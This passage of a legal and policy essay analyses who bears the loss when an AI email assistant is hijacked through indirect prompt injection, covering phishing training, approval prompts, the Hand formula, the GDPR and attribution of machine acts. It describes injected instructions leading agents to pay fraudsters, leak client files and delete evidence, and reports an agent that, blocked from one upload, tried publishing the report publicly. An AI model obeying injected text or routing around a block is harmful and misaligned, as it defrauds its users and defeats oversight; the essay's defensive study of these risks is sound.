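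The best argument for keeping employees involved is that they report suspicious emails quickly. The company that worked with Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun gave staff a button for reporting them. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If a fraudster wrote to 100 people at a firm, at least one would probably report the email within five minutes, and the security team could then remove it from the other inboxes. In the last five months of the experiment, the reports covered 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns. Automated checks dealt with most reports, so the security team had only one or two emails a day to examine.

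It is less clear whether training makes employees more vigilant about reporting phishing. According to DomainTools' summary, Verizon's 2025 breach report suggested that training in how to report was having a positive effect. Hydari and colleagues found that reporting rose by only 0.8 percentage points after employees clicked on a phishing email and received a lesson, and Rozema and Davis found no significant effect on the number or speed of reports. A convenient reporting button and prompt thanks may matter more. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees reported more after learning that they had correctly identified a phishing email.

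Defenders of training also say it builds a security culture, in which staff talk about threats and admit mistakes early. That is plausible but hard to measure, and punishment could undermine it. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, the security team wanted stiffer penalties for persistent clickers. Someone who expects a penalty has a reason to keep quiet about a click while the bank could still stop the payment.

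### Blaming the person who clicked

An employer suing an employee who clicked on a phishing link, or a defendant seeking to reduce a victim's damages for comparative fault, would have to show that the person took less than reasonable care. A training certificate proves that she attended and perhaps that she knew better, but not that she could reliably apply that knowledge to hundreds of emails a week. In the San Diego study, how recently someone had taken the annual course did not usefully predict whether they would click.

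The number of people who clicked further weakens the accusation. When more than half of a workforce falls for at least one simulated phishing email within eight months, a single click looks more like an ordinary lapse than a failure of character. Common behaviour can still be unreasonable. Many drivers glance at their phones, and courts still hold them liable when they hit someone. But a driver can easily leave the phone in a bag, while an employee whose job is to answer email has to keep opening it.

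The results don't excuse every click. An email that fools 2% of recipients is easier to spot than one that fools 31%, so a court ought to look at the particular message, as Lord Summers did when he asked whether the misspellings should have alerted Patricia Reilly. Defendants can also use the pooled studies. If training greatly improves knowledge, a trained employee had more reason than an untrained one to recognise an obvious fraud, even if she was not much more likely to do so.

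This evidence is harder for an employer to answer than for an employee. If the employer knew that its staff would sometimes click malicious links even after training, it can't easily argue that a course was all the protection it needed to provide. Its best reply is that regulators and insurers asked for the course.

### When there is no click

The argument about zero-click attacks doesn't depend on any of these experiments. In ordinary phishing, a loss requires three steps: the message gets past the filters, the recipient clicks, and the click leads to harm. If *f*, *c* and *h* are the chances of each step, given the ones before it, the chance of a loss is *f* × *c* × *h*. Training acts on *c*. When an agent reads the mail, the chance becomes *f* × *a* × *h*, where *a* is the chance that the agent obeys the instructions hidden in the message. That product doesn't depend on the user's alertness,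 so even a course that reduced *c* to zero would leave the risk from the agent unchanged.

A user's lawyer would be wise to keep the two arguments separate, because a better course or a better study could undermine the claim that training barely works. Researchers still disagree about that claim, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the efficacy of simulation training "a hotly-debated topic". A course that really worked would make it fairer to blame people who click, but no fairer to blame the owner of the accounting firm for failing to spot a message that she never opened.

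Security specialists already deal with intrusions that give employees nothing to notice. About 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report began with attackers exploiting software vulnerabilities, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). After a break-in through an unpatched server, investigators usually ask who was responsible for the patch, not whether employees had completed security training. Hijacking an email assistant is more like exploiting an unpatched server than sending an employee a fake invoice, even though the attack arrives by email.

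Agents also weaken the reporting system that worked well in the Lain experiment. Employees can report only what they see, so when an assistant has acted on a message overnight, the first useful report will probably be about a strange payment or a sent message that nobody remembers writing. Teaching staff to report these quickly and call the bank could still save money after the attack has succeeded.

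### Training the people who set up agents

Whoever sets up an agent still makes decisions that affect the risk, such as which accounts to connect. None of the field experiments above tested training for these decisions, but there are reasons to expect it to work better than phishing training.

The person setting up an agent makes a few choices, usually without a fraudster hurrying them, and a colleague can check the settings before anything goes wrong. Knowledge is also more useful here. An office manager who has never heard of indirect prompt injection has little reason to see danger in letting an assistant both read email from strangers and pay bills. One who understands it might keep the payment account disconnected or limit the assistant to known suppliers. Training suits this task better because it improves knowledge far more reliably than split-second behaviour.

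The phishing research still gives grounds for caution. Busy people who bought an agent to save time may click through a course on its permissions as quickly as the hospital staff closed their lessons. If reminders help more than content does, a quarterly request to review an agent's permissions might achieve more than an hour of video. An employer could test the course by randomly assigning some administrators to it, comparing the permissions that they and their untrained colleagues grant, and then sending emails containing harmless injected instructions to see which agents follow them.

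Even a successful training course could only limit the damage from a hijacked agent, and the administrator would still have to weigh each restriction on the agent against the work she wants it to do.

Private users are in a weaker position. The individual in the invented case has no employer to provide training and no security team to review the settings. That person will learn about the danger mostly from the setup screens of a vendor that wants customers to connect their accounts.

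## Whether approval prompts give the decision back

A vendor can also involve the user after setup by making the agent ask before it acts. This approval prompt could let the user stop a hijacked agent before it sends money, but only if the user reads the prompt before clicking "allow".

### Ways of asking

The simplest approach is to ask the user about every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was built to request approval for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that nobody can start a large task and walk away. Other agents ask only about risky actions, such as payments or deletions, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as risky. Some browser agents also have a supervised mode, in which they work on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user watches.

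A vendor can also have a second AI model approve the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to block dangerous actions, and it goes back to asking the user if the agent keeps getting blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change and reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers thought they were in a general coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The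 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was defending a product decision, and the testers had no files of their own at stake. But users' habits suggest that people are no more careful at their own desks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. Experience seems to make people more permissive. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This may partly be because the agent has earned their trust. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based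 on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of problems with agents handling files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

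Programmers may face hundreds of prompts a day, but most people do not. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Excluding the most innocent one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, they still approved 32%. About a third let the assistant read private messages or buy a $25 lounge pass.

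Asking users less often didn't help. For a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred only ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 81% of them and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. The excessive actions came from an over-eager assistant, not an attacker, and participants lost nothing by approving them. Some may have approved an action because they wanted what it offered, such as a lounge pass.

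### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it over three weeks with 102 students, who installed and ranked phone apps each weekday from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before starting, the students learned which four permissions they must refuse, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and passed a quiz on them. At first they refused 87% of the apps that requested one. By the end, students who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%. Refusals fell even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

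Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still only 45.5% when it was wrong.

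The bias is not always so strong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the general public showed automation bias, measured as switching from their own answer to follow incorrect advice, in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Forming an opinion first probably helps. A person facing an approval prompt seldom has one, because the agent has done the work and the prompt may be the first they hear of it.

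### What a real decision requires

A click on "allow" counts as a decision only if the user has the relevant facts, time to consider them and the competence to judge them. The user must also be able to refuse without losing the product's main function.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a truthful prompt can leave out a crucial fact. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the prompt omits that the file contains the raw data. Eighty volunteers, each using one of four prompts, judged requests of this general kind, half of which were unsafe.

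| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

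Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Better prompts also take twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take 55 minutes. People try to limit this kind of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

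Technical training doesn't seem to make people better at noticing when an agent misbehaves. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly hijacked. Only 8.6% spotted anything odd when they got just a notice at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them because the output looked suspicious. Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else. The alert helped a good deal where checking was easy, as with a strange cover letter, but for an email agent that leaked information and deleted the evidence, it raised detection only from 9.3% to 15%. Similarly, in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent readily caught faults that produced a visible failure but often missed silent ones while feeling confident.

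A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing, because an agent that is blocked one way may try another. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to reject a whole approach and not only a single step. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. If a user had refused the first upload instead, they might not have expected to have to refuse again.

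### The $18,000 prompt

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical email assistant adds an approval prompt. Before the payment leaves the accounting firm, the owner's phone shows the amount, $18,000, and the name of an office supplier, with buttons to allow or deny the payment.

The prompt doesn't show the user the most useful facts, which are that the request came from an unopened message from a stranger and that the firm has never paid this account. If the assistant writes the payment description, a hijacked assistant could describe the payment as overdue rent. The vendor could fix this by having ordinary software, outside the model, fill in the recipient's account, its payment history and the source of the request.

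She has time in principle, since a bill can wait until morning, but the prompt may be waiting with a dozen genuine ones when she sits down before her first client. Warnings can slow people down at this point. Laboratory experiments in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that warnings interrupted habitual mobile payments, most of all at medium risk, although people who slow down may still pay.

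She is competent to make the decision in the prompt. She doesn't need to understand prompt injection to know whether her firm owes anyone $18,000, and the private user in the same position would probably be even more startled. A false bill for $180 would be harder to spot, as would a real supplier's invoice with a changed account number.

Refusing this one payment would, at worst, make a bill late. But if the assistant asks about every bill, she has to approve them one by one, which she bought it to avoid. A prompt used only for large payments to new recipients, showing facts from outside the model, would probably have saved the $18,000. It wouldn't have protected the 400 tax records unless the vendor also required a prompt before the assistant sent client files to a new address.

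### What the click is worth in law

Suppose she clicks "allow" anyway. The legal effect of that click is unsettled, and the two sides would describe it very differently.

The vendor would say she consented, since the prompt gave the amount and the recipient and she could have refused. It would add that businesses could hardly operate if customers could disown their approvals. If that failed, it would argue comparative fault, saying a court should reduce her damages because a careful owner would have looked for the invoice. The Frontier Model Forum's view that users share responsibility for security supports this argument. A rule that ignored approvals altogether would also give users less reason to read them.

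Her lawyer would answer that consent extends only to what she understood, so someone who approves sending a file to the auditor has not agreed to disclose the raw invoices hidden inside it. The lawyer would also argue that the vendor is at fault because it chose a safeguard that it knew would often fail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and its own experiment measured the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more broadly that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the system shapes the attention and confidence behind it. Carmakers that told drivers to supervise a self-driving car have faced a similar argument.

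Whether the user or the vendor has the better case should depend on the prompt. The user does when a vendor sends dozens of vague requests a day and then relies on one of the clicks, especially now that automatic checks have done much better in testing. The vendor has the better case when the prompt was rare, specific and easy to check, because an owner who sees one large payment request a month can't claim the fatigue of a programmer on her fiftieth prompt. Even then, a court may excuse the owner, as Lord Summers excused Reilly for clicking through the bank's warning.

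Automatic approval changes the dispute over responsibility because the vendor can no longer cite the user's click. If the second model approves a fraudulent payment, the user has done nothing except leave the default on. The vendor may then cite its general advice. Anthropic, for instance, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

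European legislators have written some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the "provider", usually the vendor in this report's terms, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't expressly mention time. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

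Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A tool that scores job applicants' CVs would normally qualify, but an assistant that sorts mail and pays bills would not, so neither victim in the invented case could expect much help from it.

It also does not apply yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the amending law as in force since July.

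Article 14 also doesn't determine who is liable when oversight fails. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the Act requires human oversight of diagnostic tools without dividing responsibility between the human and the system's makers. A claimant could still cite Article 14 as evidence of what careful design involves. Since it requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for automation bias, a vendor would find it awkward to call that bias the user's carelessness.

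## Negligence when the user has no precaution to take

A user was careless only if there was a precaution she should have taken. The best-known test for which precautions people must take comes from an American case in which the party that suffered the loss was partly to blame.

In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor retied a row of barges carelessly. The barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

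In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank shared the blame. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, since crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour and some crews could be expected to be careless. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

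Feldman and Kim (2005) explain in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the barge owner bore none of the loss from the collision. Judge Learned Hand saw no reason to think that the tug's crew would have listened to an attendant who complained about the lines, so he reduced the owner's recovery only for the part of the loss that the owner could have prevented.

Hand put no figures into his formula, and judges and juries usually decide what was reasonable without arithmetic. Invented figures are still useful for comparing what a vendor, a deployer and a user could each have done about a hijacked agent.

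### What each precaution adds

The formula has to be applied at the margin, by comparing the cost of each additional precaution with the further loss it would prevent. Otherwise, a second lock would look worthwhile on a door that already has a good one.

Suppose the email assistant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of sending $18,000 to a criminal, an expected loss of $9 per user. For $3 per user, the vendor could add a control that stops 80% of these payments. For $4, mostly in staff time, the deployer could set a limit that stops half of the payments that would otherwise go through. The user could read all the mail before the agent does, at a cost of $500. That is a low estimate, since at $50 an hour it allows her less than two minutes a day.

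| Precaution taken | Yearly cost | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| Deployer's limit | $4 | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Vendor's control | $3 | $1.80 | $4.80 |
| Both of these | $7 | $0.90 | $7.90 |
| User reads all mail | $500 | $0 at best | $500 or more |

The vendor's control costs $3 and saves $7.20. The deployer's limit costs $4 and saves $4.50 if the vendor has done nothing. Once the vendor has added its control, the limit saves only $0.90 and is no longer worth adding. Reading the mail saves at most $9, and probably less, because a person would not see text that the attacker had hidden. Reading everything would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk exceeded 1 in 36.

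The care a deployer owes therefore depends on the vendor. Feldman and Kim write that a court could judge the deployer by what the vendor actually did or by what the vendor should have done. If neither company takes any precaution, the deployer is negligent under the first approach, since its limit would have cost $4 and saved $4.50. It is not negligent under the second, because with a proper vendor control in place the limit would have saved only $0.90. Feldman and Kim argue that Hand took the first approach, since he expected barge owners to guard against careless tug crews. If courts follow him, a deployer that knows its vendor has left out a basic protection can't simply blame the vendor.

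The vendor is negligent under both approaches, because its control would cost $3 and save $3.60 even after the deployer has set its limit. The threat of liability should also persuade the vendor to add the control. Suppose that courts split a loss equally when both companies are negligent. A vendor without the control would then pay $4.50 per user whether the deployer is careless (half of $9) or careful (all of the remaining $4.50), which is more than the $3 the control costs.

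Nobody has reliable figures for these risks. The vendor's control would still pass the test at any yearly risk above 1 in 4,800, but at the original risk the control would fail if it cost $8. The burden also includes lost usefulness. A control that blocked genuine invoices from new suppliers might cost customers far more than $3, and the vendor could fairly argue this in court.

### Accidents that only one side can prevent

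In this example the vendor is the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace the inquiry into fault with simpler strict liability rules aimed at that party. He aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, spreading the losses and running the legal system.

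*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes placing liability on the party best suited to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them. This test also supports holding the vendor liable, because the vendor can study attacks across all its customers, while a user may encounter only one successful attack in a lifetime.

Even if a court can identify the least-cost avoider, the parties may not have known who it was beforehand. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that when neither party knows the other's costs, each may spend too little on safety, because care by one reduces the risk of liability for both. This could easily happen with vendors and deployers, because a deployer can seldom inspect the vendor's defences, and the vendor may not know how carefully each customer has limited its agent.

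Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes bilateral accidents, which both the injurer and the victim can help prevent, from unilateral ones, which only the injurer can. His examples of unilateral accidents include a water main that floods a basement and a surgeon who performs the wrong procedure on an anaesthetised patient. He concedes that the patient could have hired a second surgeon to watch the first, but not at a reasonable price. Similarly, a user could supervise an email assistant by reading every email, but that would take the effort the assistant was bought to save.

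Comparative fault doesn't reduce a victim's damages when she had no worthwhile precaution to take. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), *x* is the injurer's spending on care, *y* is the victim's, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of a harm *h*. The best levels of care, *x*\* and *y*\*, minimise the total cost, *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's damages if she spent less than *y*\*. If any spending on care would cost her more than it saved in expected harm, *y*\* is zero. She can't spend less than zero, so a negligent injurer owes her the whole loss.

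On these figures, a vendor that left out the $3 control should repay the private user's entire $18,000. An employee who opens a fake invoice herself is in a different position because she could have taken a precaution, even if training does little to help people take it.

The same reasoning can leave the user without compensation. Suppose the vendor did add the control, and the payment was one of the 20% that it misses. The vendor has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing in negligence, and the user bears the full $18,000 although she had no sensible precaution to take. The vendor's price also doesn't reflect these remaining losses. As Shavell explains, customers who underestimate such a risk will buy too much of the product.

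*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* finds several weaknesses in the Hand formula that favour strict liability, but treats victims' own conduct as a reason to keep negligence. That reason is weak when victims have no useful precaution to take, so strict liability is easier to defend for zero-click attacks than for collisions between cars and pedestrians.

### The decision to switch the agent on

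Vendors will object that the user still made a decision, but made it earlier. She chose to buy the assistant, switch it on and link it to her bank. She knew it would read messages from strangers, and there was a published warning that such messages could mislead it. She enjoyed the time it saved her. Only she knew how much money was in the account and how much losing it would hurt her.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) supports this view with his framework, Promise Theory, which treats people and software as independent actors that can promise only their own behaviour. Under this framework, whoever accepts a service is responsible for relying on it, and the user at the end of the chain has "final responsibility for using the entire chain of service in the first place".

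The vendors can also rely on Hand's judgment, because the barge attendant's mistake also came before the accident. He had already been gone for 21 hours when it happened. A private user is her own deployer, so she was responsible for setting the $4 payment limit. If the vendor had left out its own control, that limit was worth more than it cost.

The objection is serious, but its force depends on what the user could have known and changed when she set up the assistant. She could learn from a general warning that agents are sometimes hijacked, but not whether this particular assistant had the vendor's control. She therefore could not know whether her limit would save $4.50 or only $0.90. She would be entitled to assume that a reputable vendor had taken an obvious precaution.

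Shavell analyses a similar problem in which diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that improves its hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because customers don't notice the improvement. If restaurants aren't liable, they will all take too little care. The diners have knowingly accepted the average risk, but Shavell concludes that courts should not let the restaurants use this as a defence. A vendor that relies on a general warning about prompt injection is asking for the same defence.

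To be negligent, the user must also have had a sensible alternative. She could have prevented the loss by not linking her bank account, but then the assistant couldn't have paid her bills. If that service is worth $60 a year to her, reasonable care doesn't require her to give it up to avoid a $9 risk. If she never wanted the service and linked the account only because a setup screen suggested it, she would have lost almost nothing by disconnecting it, and a court could fairly reduce her damages.

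A court could find a user negligent if she ignored a clearly explained payment cap that took 15 seconds to set. Setting it would take about 20 cents of her time, less than the $0.90 the cap would save even with the vendor's control in place. Vendors therefore influence how much care their customers owe. A vendor that puts a clear cap on the setup screen makes the precaution easy and gains a partial defence, while one that hides it four menus down makes the precaution harder and weakens its own case. A vendor that can offer a cap can usually also switch it on by default, which would cost even less.

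The comparison with the barge fails in one respect, because an attendant on board would have seen the water coming in and called for help, whereas a user sitting beside her phone all night would have seen only an unread email. Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and declined to say whether an attendant had to be aboard at night.

Burgess only partly supports the vendor's position. He expects the AI agent to protect its user from harm, holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, and accepts that negligent policies could shift the blame. He also argues that accepting the terms and conditions makes the user responsible for safe use, but admits that people often agree to them "with only half a thought".

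Contract terms also bind only those who agree to them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), notes that agreements between vendors and businesses do not bind consumers or regulators. A promise by the accounting firm not to sue its vendor would therefore not bind the firm's clients.

### When a criminal intervenes

A careless vendor may still argue that the criminal caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime, and they may treat the crime as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation. They usually don't when the precaution was supposed to prevent that kind of crime. If a house-sitter goes out and leaves the front door open, a burglar walking in doesn't excuse the house-sitter, whose job was to keep burglars out.

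The same reasoning applies to indirect prompt injection. Vendors build controls against injected instructions because attackers use such instructions. If an attack automatically excused a vendor that had left out the control, the duty to provide it would have no effect. Vendors also warn about these attacks themselves, which makes an ordinary one foreseeable.

The chain of causation is more likely to break when the crime goes beyond the danger the vendor should have guarded against. For example, an attacker might bribe one of the firm's employees to switch off the vendor's control. Or a thief might find a client's address in the stolen tax records and burgle her house months later, and a court could well consider the burglary too remote from the vendor's carelessness.

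Even if a third party's crime doesn't excuse the defendant, the claimant must still identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant omitted. American hotels have a duty to protect guests against foreseeable crime. In a 1987 case, an intruder forced his way past a chained but unlocked sliding door and attacked a hotel guest. She failed to prove that any cost-effective measure would have prevented the attack, according to H2O's casebook summary, *Dula McCarty, Plaintiff-Appellant, v. Pheasant Run, Inc., Defendant-Appellee*. Judge Richard Posner applied the Hand formula and refused to hold the hotel liable.

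The claimant must then prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In the invented example, the vendor's control stops 80% of fraudulent payments, so it would probably have stopped this one. The deployer's limit stops only half, which isn't enough to meet the test, but evidence about the actual attack can still prove the point. If the limit was a $5,000 cap on payments to new recipients, it would certainly have stopped an $18,000 payment to a stranger.

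### What the deployer owes

The accounting firm is a victim in the loss of its own $18,000, but the clients whose tax records it lost may consider it careless. The clients didn't choose the assistant, set its permissions or know that it existed. They had no precaution to take, so the firm could not reduce their damages by blaming them.

The firm may also owe its clients a stricter duty than the earlier figures suggest. If each of the 400 stolen records causes $200 of harm, that brings the total loss to $98,000 and the expected loss to $49 a year. If the vendor's control removes 80% of that, $9.80 remains. A limit that covered outgoing files as well as payments, and still cost $4, would save another $4.90. Because the saving exceeds the cost, the accountant could not reasonably do without the limit, though a private user could.

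This result depends heavily on the $200, and the loss of privacy is hard to price. Brenner Johnson (2020), in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc*, rewrites the hotel case as a feminist dissent and objects that courts using the Hand formula often undervalue the loss of personal autonomy in sexual violence cases. The theft of a tax record is a far less serious injury, but a court that counted only the record's resale value would make a similar mistake.

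A deployer's most important precaution is to restrict permissions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The firm's assistant had all three, and the firm could have removed one by letting it send files only to approved addresses or by keeping it out of the tax folder.

Separate accounts would have limited the damage further. One agent could sort the mail without access to client records, and another could work on those records without reading messages from strangers. For paying bills, the firm could link a bank account that held only a month's expenses. It could also give the assistant its own login, so an investigator could tell the assistant's actions from the owner's.

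Logs are more useful after an attack than during one. They may show which message the assistant read, what it did next and whether the vendor's control was running. A firm without logs might be unable to prove its vendor was at fault, and could have to pay for the vendor's mistake.

A court should not expect a ten-person firm to build its own defence against prompt injection, but it can reasonably expect the firm to choose a vendor with some care, use the available settings and ask why an email assistant needs to open tax records. These expectations will probably rise. According to PYMNTS, Frankfurt Kurnit warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are firmly established.

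### Who has to prove that security was adequate

In an ordinary negligence case, the clients would have to prove that the firm was careless, even though all the evidence might be on the firm's or the vendor's computers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more favorable to them. Under the GDPR, the firm would be the "controller" of the tax records, because it decides why and how to use them. The vendor would probably be a "processor", which handles them on the firm's behalf.

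Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and severity of harm. These factors are close to Hand's three variables, though the article contains no formula. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. A controller or processor escapes liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event behind the damage.

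The leading ruling on how these articles apply after a hack is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and that data from them was online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone might use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary precautions and couldn't be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was deficient.

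The Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not eliminate them. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the measures were inappropriate. National courts must examine the substance of the measures and how they worked in practice, and cannot simply accept an expert's report that they were appropriate.

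A controller can also be liable when cybercriminals commit the breach. According to the Court of Justice, such a breach is attributable to the controller only if the controller made it possible by failing to meet its own obligations. Even then, the controller can avoid liability by proving that its failure did not cause the damage. This is close to the common-law position on intervening crime, except that the controller bears the burden of proof.

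If the accounting firm were in the EU, it would therefore have to justify giving an assistant that reads mail from strangers access to the tax folder. Its best defence would be records of its permission settings, its reasons for choosing them and the assistant's actions. A firm that had accepted every default and kept no logs would have little evidence to offer. Its clients could claim compensation for a well-founded fear that their records would be misused, even if nobody had misused them yet, but they would have to prove that they had felt that fear.

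The firm could not use Article 82 to recover its own $18,000, because the right belongs to the people whose data is involved. But if it had to compensate its clients in full, the same article would let it recover part of that money from the vendor, in proportion to the vendor's responsibility. The UK has kept nearly identical provisions since leaving the EU, but its courts can depart from the 2023 ruling on the burden of proof.

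## Whose act it is when a machine acts

A negligence claim depends on what a person did or failed to do. But in some disputes the parties must first settle whether a person did anything. Suppose that on the night of the attack the accounting firm's hijacked assistant also orders $6,000 of laptops on credit from an honest online shop. The shop sends them to an address the attacker supplied, and then sends a bill. The owner says she never ordered the laptops. The shop replies that her assistant did, using her account, and that the order looked like any other.

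Attribution is the legal step of treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company. Courts and legislatures have mostly attributed a machine's acts to whoever was using it. They have been much less willing to attribute knowledge or intent in the same way, so a company may owe a debt incurred through its software and still have a defence to a hacking charge.

### Contracts that nobody read

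The main American authority is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. It was written with automated ordering systems in mind, but it defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start actions or respond to messages without a person reviewing them, which also covers the email assistant. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The commentary treats the electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

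Under section 14, a contract can exist even if no human agreed to it, but that doesn't prove this order was the firm's act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly upholds a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The commentary on section 9 treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, which helps the shop, but it was written before there were agents that a stranger could steer with an email.

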